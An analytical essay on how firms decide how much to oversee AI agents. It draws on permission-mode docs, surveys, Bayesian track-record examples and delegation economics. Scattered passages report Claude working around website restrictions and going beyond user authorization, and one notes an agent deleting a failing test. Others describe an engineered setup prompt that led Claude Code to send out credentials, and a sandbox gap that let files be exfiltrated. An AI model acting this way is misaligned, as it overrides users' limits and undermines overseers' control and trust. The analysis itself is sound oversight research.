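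In August, Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default for individuals and small teams. Instead, a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists this as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. Large organizations moved more slowly. The new mode was initially optional on enterprise accounts, to give administrators time to review it, and administrators could fix one setting for all their staff. An individual developer's impatience therefore predicts what happens at a start-up better than what happens at a bank.

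### The pressure from competitors

Trust might make a firm willing to loosen its limits on AI agents, and competition might force it to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that companies will have to rely more on AI to stay competitive, and that those that use it best will dominate their markets. He treats this as a case of natural selection, which needs only variation, copying and differences in how often variants spread.

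Limits on agents seem to meet these conditions. Firms set them differently and copy settings from one another and from vendors' defaults, and they are more likely to adopt settings that get more work done. Oversight can become rarer even if nobody wants less of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the same reasoning to legibility. An AI system that helps people build more intelligent successors may spread even if those successors happen to be harder to understand and therefore to control.

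Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to society. Economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. As AI supplies more of both, they depend on people less, and institutions that keep people involved in decisions have to compete with others that don't. They stress that people could lose their influence through ordinary incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, a firm would gain less each year by loosening its limits, and its cautious rivals would face less competitive pressure.

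These broad arguments about the long run don't establish what will happen to any particular limit. A company also loses ground to competitors if its agent deletes customers' records, so competition should favour whichever limits benefit the company overall, and those may be strict for an agent that moves a bank's money. The argument is strongest where loosening limits brings quick gains and the losses come later or fall on someone else.

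Competition may also increase the delay a gate causes. When one person uses one agent, the gate may add little to the time a job takes, as in the earlier example of the two-day job. But suppose each agent needs an answer every 20 minutes and each answer takes two minutes. One person can keep ten agents going by doing nothing else. If a better model works twice as fast and still asks as often per job, the same person can keep up with only five. The gate then holds back more work as the agents improve, even if they need it less.

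Something like this is already happening at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. A Fortune article, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person's input.

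Managers also have a rough estimate of what they might gain. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those customers chose to use it, so they may already have differed from the others, and more changes are not necessarily more useful changes. Managers may still act on the figure without waiting for a better study if their competitors have seen it too.

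Still, Anthropic, perhaps the company with the most experience of these agents, has not given up all oversight. In September 2026 it rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work and doing none of it fully autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

### How a clean record loosens a limit

A firm that learns correctly from experience will loosen a limit after enough successes, even if it is neither careless nor under pressure. A simple model shows this, though all the numbers in it are invented.

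The firm gains 6 per deployment by letting the agent act without approval, and an accident costs it 400. The firm does not know the risk of an accident. It starts with a Beta(1, 49) belief about that risk, as if it had already seen one accident in 50 deployments. It therefore estimates the risk at 1/50, or 2%, which makes its expected loss per deployment 0.02 × 400 = 8. Since this is more than the gain of 6, the firm restricts the agent.

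Each deployment without an accident adds one to the second number in the belief, so after *n* of them the estimated risk is 1/(50 + *n*). An accident adds one to the first number.

| Record so far | Belief | Estimated risk | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 49) | 2.00% | 8.00 | Restrict |
| 17 clean deployments | Beta(1, 66) | 1.49% | 5.97 | Loosen |
| 50 clean deployments | Beta(1, 99) | 1.00% | 4.00 | Stay loose |
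| The same 50, then an accident | Beta(2, 99) | 1.98% | 7.92 | Restrict again |
| 33 more clean deployments | Beta(2, 132) | 1.49% | 5.97 | Loosen again |

The firm breaks even at a risk of 6/400, or 1.5%, and its risk estimate drops below that after 17 clean deployments. By the 50th, the expected loss has fallen to 4. A single accident at that point raises the estimate almost to its starting value, and the firm restores the limit. It then needs another 33 clean deployments before it loosens the limit again, about twice as many as the first time.

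This is a sound way to learn if the deployments are alike, the underlying risk stays the same, and the firm notices every accident and bears the resulting losses. Even then, the record can make the agent look safer than it is. If the true risk is still 2% per deployment, there is about a 36% chance that 50 deployments in a row will be free of accidents.

While a reviewer approves the agent's actions, a lack of accidents is partly due to the reviewer. The firm should also count the mistakes the reviewer caught, since those are the accidents it would have had without the limit.

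*Hedwig* (2026), a design for a coding agent, builds a similar rule into software. In its evaluation, a simulated user who had approved 95% of earlier requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, but the agent still stopped for security-sensitive files and other serious risks. Because the rule relies on approvals rather than outcomes, a user who approves everything by reflex will give the agent an excellent record even if its work is poor.

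### When the record misleads

Rare, very large losses are the hardest to learn about in this way. Suppose one deployment in a thousand ends in a disaster costing 40,000. The expected loss is 40 per deployment, far more than the 6 gained, yet the firm has about a 95% chance of completing 50 deployments without a disaster. If it started from the same belief as before, it would need more than 6,600 deployments without a disaster to justify loosening the limit.

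A new model also weakens the record, because the successes were the old model's. In the example, the firm can keep the limit loose if it thinks at least 17 of its 50 clean deployments still apply, and should restore it if fewer do. A permission rule saved in a settings file stays in force either way. Harder tasks also weaken the record, but less noticeably. Many Codex users now send jobs of eight hours or more, and any trust they built on one-hour jobs may not carry over.

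When the harm falls on others, a firm can interpret its record correctly and still choose badly. If customers bear 300 of the 400 lost in an accident, the firm expects to lose only 2 per deployment at the initial risk of 2%, so it loosens the limit from the start, even though the total expected loss is still 8. An accident after 50 clean deployments would not make the firm restore the limit, because its own expected loss would again be about 2.

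Imitation can spread the mistake. If 100 firms loosen their limits while the true risk is 2% per deployment, about 82 of them will have had no accident after ten deployments each, and those firms will be 60 ahead of their cautious rivals. But the accidents are so expensive that the 100 firms will be 20 worse off on average than if they had kept their limits. A manager looking at how competitors are doing will mostly see firms that gained from loosening.

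Experience can also make a firm too cautious. If the first deployment ends in an accident, the estimated risk rises to nearly 4%, and the firm needs 83 deployments without an accident before it should loosen the limit. If it withdraws the agent altogether, it will never reach that number.

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a clean deployment. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how that agreement can shift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, though the design did not allow for any such damage. Engineers analysed the damage, judged it to be within a safety margin and cleared the next flight. As the shuttles kept returning, they came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan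 called this the normalization of deviance, and stressed that the people involved mostly followed their organization's rules.

The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had a 2% risk of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 62% of the time, so the record was weak evidence of safety even before anyone reinterpreted the seal damage. NASA also knew that some flights had returned with damaged seals, which was more informative than the number of safe returns.

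Firms that use agents face the same temptation to record a warning as a success. Baumann and colleagues found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, against 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Such a flaw may do no harm for months, and the deployment looks clean until it does. Near misses are just as easy to record wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites with minimal impact, and a firm could record such a case as either an accident or a clean run. The firm would do better to decide what counts as an accident before the agent starts work, when nobody has a good record to protect yet.

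## The view that better controls let firms delegate more

The firm in the invented example needed 17 clean deployments before it could sensibly loosen its limit. Suppose it instead finds a way to spot and reverse wrong actions quickly, so that an accident costs 200 rather than 400. At the same 2% risk, the expected loss per deployment falls from 8 to 4, which is less than the 6 the firm gains by skipping approval. The firm can then let the agent act alone from the first day, without a track record.

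On this view, a firm can let an agent do more if it can see, stop and undo the agent's actions. Many firms may be waiting for such controls. HFS Research's survey of 545 executives, run with Genpact, found that 92% expected agents to fundamentally change how work gets done, yet nearly 80% still ran them in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions.

A more modest version of the claim is that better controls reduce how much performance firms give up for oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that AI developers "expand the Pareto frontier", which means finding designs that perform better for a given level of safety. Some designs may improve both performance and safety, but more often a better design only reduces the performance lost to safety. Firms using such a design still have to decide how much performance to give up for more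 oversight.

### Limits on actions and limits on reach

An approval gate limits individual actions, while a sandbox or a read-only login limits which files and systems the agent can affect at all. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask first.

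A firm can safely give an AI agent more autonomy by narrowing its permissions. An approval gate takes up someone's attention every time the agent reaches it, whereas a limit on what the agent can access or change takes effort to set up but little afterwards, and it holds whether or not anyone is watching. If an agent can alter only a copy of one folder, the firm can throw the copy away when the agent makes mistakes, so it has little reason to approve each step the agent takes there.

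Claude Code is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users tired of its approval prompts within weeks. They approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent change files in the project folder but blocks network access by default.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic presents this as a gain in both security and autonomy, and writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight".

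Limiting what an agent can access can also stop attacks that an approval gate would miss. In a test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the employee, the model's safeguards had nothing abnormal to detect. Anthropic concluded that only a limit on files or outgoing connections would have reliably stopped the theft.

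OpenAI has had a similar experience with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

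Trębacz and colleagues also found that frequent approval prompts drive people to abandon the limits on their agents. Some users switch to a mode with no sandbox, and a sizable minority at OpenAI had written rules that approved every command beginning with "python". A strict approval policy can therefore leave a firm with less oversight than a looser one that its staff tolerate.

### Control without legibility

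The 84% figure measures interruptions, not finished work or accidents. It is also better evidence about control than about legibility. A firm that relaxes oversight because its agent has access to very little has less need to see what the agent does, but can't necessarily see it any better.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which it ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the user's system. Customers' security teams then found that their software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. The sandbox gave customers more control over a fairly autonomous agent, but they lost some visibility into what it did.

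Firms can recover much of that legibility by keeping good records. OpenAI logs Codex users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections (OpenAI, 2026). When security software flags something odd, an AI agent reads those logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Nobody has to approve the routine steps, but staff can still reconstruct them. This combination of narrow reach and usable records is the strongest case for the view that firms can have both capable agents and oversight. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell these agents, and their employees are better able than most to judge what a coding agent is doing.

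### The EY survey

The main evidence from a wider range of organizations is the accounting and consulting firm EY's first Trust in Agentic AI survey, published in December 2026. Its headline was that organizations with connected controls are more likely to report greater savings (EY, 2026). EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, which EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

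| Respondents' answers | With the full controls | Others |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% |
| The same for regulatory filings | 46% | 24% |
| Named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |
| Prevented every incorrect action from taking effect, among those that had seen one | 77% | 62% |

The 6% is about 105 organizations. In a random sample of that size, the 21-point gap on financial transactions would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

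A more serious problem is that well-run organizations may be more likely both to build better controls and to delegate. Suppose 60% of well-run organizations would let agents handle payments without approval, compared with 25% of the rest, whatever controls they have. If 83% of organizations with full controls are well run, and 23% of those without, the survey would show 54% and 33% even if the controls had no effect. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with organizations that already delegate a lot building controls to cope.

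The answers on savings and errors are also weak evidence. Ranking savings among the leading benefits doesn't show how much anyone saved, and willingness to delegate payments doesn't show that agents handle them well. The reported gap in stopping errors may be smaller than the real one, because organizations with poor detection may have missed some of the errors that got through. EY also has an interest in the result, since it sells AI accountability services and promises clients on its *Know Your AI* page that they can "move faster and scale responsibly".

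The survey also shows that many organizations delegate without the full controls. It found that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, and at most about one in seven of these organizations have the full controls. Some of the others may have good controls on only their most important agents, which EY's measure would not count. Still, only 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported a similar gap in a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

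An earlier EY poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies suggests why firms may delegate before they have adequate controls. According to the summary in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 47% of those piloting or deploying agents said their company had bypassed its governance process to meet a deadline. This seems to reflect competitive pressure more than a considered response to better controls. Among companies that put deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. This suggests that better information can also lead a firm to delegate less.

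### Will firms use up the added safety?

Even if better controls lead firms to delegate more, total harm may not fall. If controls halve the expected loss per job, the total expected loss falls only if the firm gives its agents fewer than twice as many equally risky jobs. In the example at the start of this section, the firm initially approved every action. After it improved its controls and stopped approving each action, it was better off by 2 per deployment but exposed to an expected loss of 4 that approval might have prevented.

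Accident researchers call this kind of response risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that mandatory safety equipment in cars had not reduced American road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and some of the harm shifted to pedestrians. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and behave less carefully when something lowers their risk below it.

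Later evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a 2000 review by James Hedlund, which found risk compensation in some settings and not in others. Compensation depended on how visible the safety measure was, how much effect people thought it had, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had over the situation. All four factors point towards compensation in a firm that buys controls for its agents, because the manager knows about the controls, expects them to work, wants more done and can change the settings. But nearly all the research concerns injuries and health, so it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a company.

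Whether a new control reduces harm also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the AI check that has since replaced manual approval as the default for many users. In testing, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who had reviewed every action carefully.

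By a rough calculation, users would have to give the agent about 70% more work of the same kind to cancel the improvement, well above the 25% rise in proposed code changes that Anthropic reports among business customers. The calculation assumes that a quarter of sessions previously had no check, in line with the share that started in a mode that skips prompts, and that reviewers in the other sessions missed 5% of dangerous actions. The 5% figure is invented and probably generous to the reviewers. Under these assumptions, about 29 in every 100 dangerous actions would have gone ahead before the change, and 17 after it. If users had reviewed every session with the same 5% miss rate, however, the number would have risen from 5 to 17 even with no extra delegation.

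*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, makes a more pessimistic argument by comparing AI developers to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. If an AI system is bound to fail eventually, and its failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, a measure that only postpones failure does harm. A sandbox is a partial answer because it limits how bad a failure can be, whereas approval prompts only make failure less likely. But firms can expand what the sandbox allows. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that this access is now routine. The company says accidents have become less likely but could do more damage, and it gives no estimate of the combined effect.

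Boundaries can also have gaps. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use a malicious file to send a user's documents through this connection to the attacker's Anthropic account. A firm that had stopped checking individual actions because it trusted the sandbox would have been unlikely to notice such a theft. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

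One firm's controls may also affect how careful another firm is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a second that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can backfire, while suitable standards for the two companies can improve both safety and performance. By analogy, a firm's sandbox might do less good if it led the model's supplier to take less care.

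### What this view predicts

The three views differ most clearly on what happens when a firm improves its controls and nothing else changes. Suppose two teams have the same model, work and experience with the model, and one becomes able to reverse some of the agent's actions. If better controls let firms delegate more, that team should soon stop requiring approval for the actions it can now reverse, but still require it for those it can't, such as payments to strangers. If firms value control for its own sake, neither team should change much. If trust and competition lead firms to loosen limits over time, both teams should loosen them at about the same rate.

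The view also predicts that firms will tighten limits again when a control fails. For example, a team whose logging breaks would go back to approving the agent's actions until the logging is fixed, even if the agent has no recorded mistakes.

A large company could test this by giving its teams, in random order, the ability to reverse agents' actions, then comparing approvals, finished work and losses, including losses to customers. The losses would show whether teams had offset the added safety by taking more risk. EY could run a cheaper but weaker test by returning to the same organizations next year and checking whether those that had gained full controls went on to delegate more than the rest.

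## What economics and management research says about control and delegation

For decades, economists have modelled managers' choice of how much to delegate to people who know the work better than they do. Their work helps to show whether a firm that keeps control of an AI agent is making a sensible trade-off or losing capability out of habit. In theory, the right to overrule is usually worth keeping, more so with software than with employees, but using it well takes scarce attention. Experiments suggest that people also hold on to decisions because they like being the one who decides.

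### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. This happens because a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

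A clerk who must approve every refund an AI agent proposes has formal authority over refunds. If the clerk has no time to look up the orders and approves everything, the agent has the real authority. A high approval rate doesn't show which of them is deciding, because a clerk who checks every order would also approve most refunds if the agent is usually right.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. It uses four quantities:

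- *B* is what the manager gains from the project that suits the manager best.
- *a* is the share of *B* that the manager gets, on average, from the project that suits the subordinate best. It measures how closely their interests match.
- *E* is the chance that the manager learns enough to pick a good project.
- *e* is the chance that the subordinate does.

A manager who keeps control picks the best project when well informed and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. The manager's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*, minus the disutility of the manager's attention.

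If the manager delegates, an informed subordinate picks the project and nobody can overrule the choice. An uninformed subordinate follows the manager's suggestion, if there is one. The manager's payoff is *eaB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, again less the cost of attention.

Suppose *B* is 100 and attention costs 50*E*². Suppose also that the manager pays less attention after delegating, and that the subordinate tries harder.

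| | Manager keeps control | Manager delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's chance of finding a good project (*E*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Subordinate's chance (*e*) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cost of attention | 12.5 | 2 |
| Payoff if *a* = 0.8 | 53.5 | 60 |
| Payoff if *a* = 0.6 | 49.5 | 46 |

With control and *a* = 0.8, the manager finds the best project half the time, which contributes 50 to the expected payoff. In the other half, 40% of the time the subordinate has a proposal worth 80, which adds 16. Subtracting 12.5 for attention leaves 53.5. Delegation does better than control only when *a* is above 0.67.

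These effort levels are fixed for illustration, but in the full model each person's effort responds to the other's. For instance, if the subordinate's chance stayed at 0.4, a manager with these costs would raise *E* to 0.68 when *a* is 0.8. That would lift the payoff from control to about 55, still less than 60.

Delegation does better at *a* = 0.8 because the subordinate works harder. People have less reason to investigate projects if a well-informed boss may overrule their choice, so more supervision reduces initiative. Aghion and Tirole treat this as the basic trade-off in delegating, in which the manager gets more initiative from the subordinate but loses control.

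Control can also directly reduce people's motivation. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran an experiment in which a worker started with 120 points and chose how many to give up. The manager received two points for each one given up, and could either require at least 10 or leave the choice open. Workers gave up about 23 points on average when the manager left the choice open, and about 17.5 when the manager set the minimum. Many seem to have taken the requirement as a sign of distrust.

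### An agent that does not mind being overruled

An AI agent searches a customer's order history just as thoroughly whether or not a clerk can reject its proposal, so the main benefit of delegation in the economic model, greater effort by the agent, disappears.

If *e* is 0.7 in both columns of the table, control yields 65.5 at *a* = 0.8, compared with 60 for delegation. Delegation is now better only if *a* is above 0.96. More generally, if each side puts in the same effort under both arrangements, control is better by *Ee*(1 − *a*)*B*, which is the chance that both are informed multiplied by what the manager loses when the other side's choice prevails. This amount can't be negative. On this reasoning, a firm should nearly always keep the right to overrule its agents, and the case for employee "empowerment" doesn't carry over to software.

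Limits can have other side effects, though. An agent may look for a way around a restriction, as Claude did on the websites that Anthropic investigated. A firm that relies on a limit has to allow for this, even though the agent isn't acting out of hurt pride.

The manager's attention remains scarce. With the costs used above, the manager's best level of attention is *E* = 1 − *ae*, because looking harder helps only when the agent would have missed the best choice. For an agent with *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.7, *E* is 0.44. If a better model raises both numbers to 0.95, *E* falls to about 0.10, and the share of decisions in which the manager accepts the agent's proposal without knowing enough to judge it rises from 39% to 86%.

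The firm's rules haven't changed, and the manager still has formal authority over every decision. Each reduction in the manager's attention was reasonable given the quality of the agent. Real authority can therefore pass to the agent without competition, boredom or any change to its permissions. This supports the view that limits wear away, but only in the sense that the manager reviews decisions less and less while still approving them.

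Adding more agents has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a manager with several identical subordinates, where attention to each one becomes harder to supply as the total grows. If a manager supervises ten of the agents with *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.7, the best level of attention for each falls from 0.44 to 0.044. Human subordinates take more initiative when they know their boss is too overloaded to interfere much. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should for this reason give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Software doesn't respond to the boss's workload, so a company that applies its usual staffing ratios to agents would overload its supervisors without gaining this benefit.

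Urgency reduces review too. In another extension, a manager loses sales while investigating a proposal, so the shorter the product's life, the less thoroughly the manager should investigate. A clerk is in much the same position when a customer is waiting in a chat window for a refund.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between full control and full delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager can stop the work later at some cost. Suppose reversing a decision costs 30, and the manager then discovers an alternative that would have been worth either 20 or 80 more. The manager steps in only if the alternative is worth 80 more. This arrangement preserves some of an employee's initiative. With an AI agent, the benefit is that nobody has to wait for approval, provided the firm can reverse the action.

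The model leaves out disasters. It assumes that the subordinate's favourite project brings the manager a gain on average, so *a* is above zero and an uninformed manager is right to accept it. Rare losses can greatly reduce *a*. An agent whose choices are normally worth 90% of the best one has *a* = 0.9, but if one choice in a hundred loses the firm 50 times *B*, the average falls to about 0.39. As in the earlier example, the manager may not see this if the agent's record is clean.

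The trade-off also applies only where nobody knows the right action in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone already knows that embezzling funds is wrong and more checking simply improves behaviour. Deleting a live customer database is also known to be wrong, so a firm loses hardly any useful work by blocking an agent from ever doing it.

### The people beside the agent

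Motivation still matters for the staff who work with an agent. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a firm that can give a decision to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices may be closer to what the firm wants, but an employee who won't get to decide has less reason to learn about the options. A firm that needs that learning is more likely to let the employee decide, and it may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

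A refund clerk is in a similar position. If the agent is right in 99 cases out of 100, reading carefully will change the outcome about once a day, and the clerk may reasonably stop doing it. It might be better for the firm to give the clerk fewer cases and have the clerk decide them from scratch, using the agent's findings as evidence. The clerk would then keep real authority over those cases and have a reason to understand them. However, Athey, Bryan and Gans offer theory without data, and they treat the AI as a single decision-maker, leaving out the many small actions an AI agent takes.

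*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to experts. It compares AI that can do the routine work by itself with AI that can only assist a person. The economy produces more with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable people do better when AI only assists. Their benefit involves no gain in legibility. An unsolved problem in the model produces no output and harms nobody, so the model can't show whether avoiding accidents would justify the lost output.

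The legal scholar Noam Kolt is less confident that remedies designed for people will work on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the economics and law of delegation to them and argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all be less effective on systems that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons people can't easily interpret.

### Who knows what

In the worked model, the manager's information depends on effort. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, consider how hard it is to move knowledge from one person to another. They call knowledge general if it is easy to pass on, like a price, and specific if it is hard to pass on, like a machine operator's feel for one machine. A firm can either pass the knowledge to the person with the right to decide or give that right to the person with the knowledge.

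Moving a decision down the hierarchy reduces a firm's losses from poor information, because people nearer the work know more about it, but increases its losses from conflicting aims, because those people have their own goals. The best place for the decision is the level where moving it further down would increase the second kind of loss by as much as it reduced the first. Even there, the firm will make some bad decisions for both reasons, so a few bad decisions by an agent don't prove that it has too much authority.

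Knowledge is hardest to transfer when nobody can tell in advance which piece will matter. The one fact that would have changed a decision may be obvious afterwards and easy to send, but to be sure of including it beforehand, somebody would have had to send everything. Suppose a refund clerk knows that one depot marks parcels as delivered the evening before they arrive. Nobody wrote this in the agent's instructions, because nobody thought of it. The clerk should probably keep deciding those refunds. But in a dispute with 200 messages, the agent has read all of them and the clerk has three minutes, so the agent has the specific knowledge. A single approval rule for both kinds of case gives one of the decisions to whoever knows less about it.

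Jensen and Meckling describe rules imposed from above as the most primitive way to control people. A rule written without local knowledge excludes good actions as well as bad ones. They think rules from above are efficient when headquarters has the relevant knowledge, or when the forbidden action, such as theft, is almost never useful. By this standard, a tool list that stops a refund agent from changing its own permissions is clearly efficient, but one that stops it from phoning the courier may not be.

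Unlike a machine operator, an AI agent can often write down what it has found with almost no effort. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it, so writing it down doesn't make it general in their sense. A clerk who receives a 40-page log, for example, still has to understand it before the transfer is complete.

### Asking the agent or letting it act

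*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) is the standard analysis of whether a manager should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate or make it herself based on the subordinate's report. A subordinate with different aims will slant the report, and the manager often loses more from the slanting than from letting the subordinate decide. Delegation is therefore better unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

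Suppose a subordinate orders stock for a shop. Demand may be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, with every level equally likely, and only the subordinate knows what it will be. The manager wants the order to match demand, but the subordinate wants to order 10 units more.

If the subordinate decides, every order is 10 units too high. If the manager decides after hearing a report and subtracts 10 to correct for this, a subordinate who expects the correction will exaggerate by more. The subordinate can credibly convey only whether demand is above or below 30, so the manager orders 65 or 15, the middle of each range. When demand is exactly 30, the subordinate wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so gains nothing by lying. The manager's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 units, nearly twice the 10-unit error under delegation.

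If the subordinate wants to order 30 units too many, the manager can't believe any report, so she orders 50 every time. Her typical error is then about 29, slightly less than the 30 from delegating.

A cap can improve on both. With the larger bias, the manager could let the subordinate order up to 70 units, and the typical error would fall to about 23. The subordinate's knowledge still guides orders below the cap, while the cap prevents the largest excessive orders. A spending limit on an AI agent works the same way.

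Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the manager worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. A reviewer who can only say yes or no has a veto, so this finding would count against approval gates. But it depends on how the veto works, and *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) shows that it does not hold in another reasonable model.

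It also depends on the subordinate anticipating the manager's response, which an AI agent may not do. A firm can test the ordering agent on last year's sales, find that it orders 10 units too many, and subtract 10 from its later orders. An employee would adjust to the correction, but an agent with fixed settings would not, so asking the agent for a recommendation and then deciding works well. This would work less well if the developers kept training the agent to get its preferred orders accepted, because it could then learn to exaggerate.

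### Uncertain work

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) argues that firms often keep looser control where the work is less predictable, because headquarters can't usefully supervise the steps if it doesn't know what the right steps are. A construction company that knows Canada well tells its Canadian project manager what to do, watches whether it gets done and pays a salary with a small bonus. The same company knows little about Armenia, so it leaves most decisions there to the local manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profits.

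Prendergast developed this account because the data fit poorly with the usual theory that risk makes firms rely less on performance pay. Of 11 studies of executives, three found the expected negative relationship between risk and performance pay, three found a positive one and five found neither. In all three studies of sharecropping, sharecroppers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. A later test using workplace data, *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, found that workers had more authority where risk was higher.

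A firm can't use a bonus to motivate an AI agent, but it can choose whether to check the agent's steps or its results. Prendergast's argument suggests giving the agent a fixed workflow for familiar work, and a goal for unfamiliar work, with tests of the result. This fits what Pan and colleagues found in their interviews, where the one team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox with automated tests. The argument may also help explain why Anthropic found that people were less involved in complex actions than in simple ones.

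The argument requires a good measure of results. Prendergast shows that if accounts are easier to doctor in Armenia than in Canada, the conclusion can reverse, and the company should keep closer control in Armenia. Results are hard to measure in a lot of office work too. It is unclear how to draft a good merger strategy, for instance, or how to recognize one. An agent can also satisfy a measure without doing what the firm wanted, such as by deleting a test that its code fails. In such work, a firm has a good reason to keep people close to the decisions, even though they supervise the work badly.

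### What happened when firms could see more

Jensen and Meckling expected firms to delegate more as control technology improved. The view that good controls let firms hand more work to AI agents is the same prediction. The American trucking industry provided a test in the late 1980s, when on-board computers first let companies see how their drivers drove.

Some truck drivers own their trucks and others drive the company's. Owners look after their engines because they pay for the wear, but they can also refuse loads, which makes it harder for the company's dispatcher to arrange return trips. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), reasoned that if a computer recorded speed and braking, drivers would have less need to own their trucks to have a reason to drive carefully. Companies could then own more of the trucks and avoid disputes over return trips.

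The study used government surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. By 1992, about 35% of company-driven trucks on hauls of 500 miles or more had a computer, compared with about 10% of owner-driven ones.

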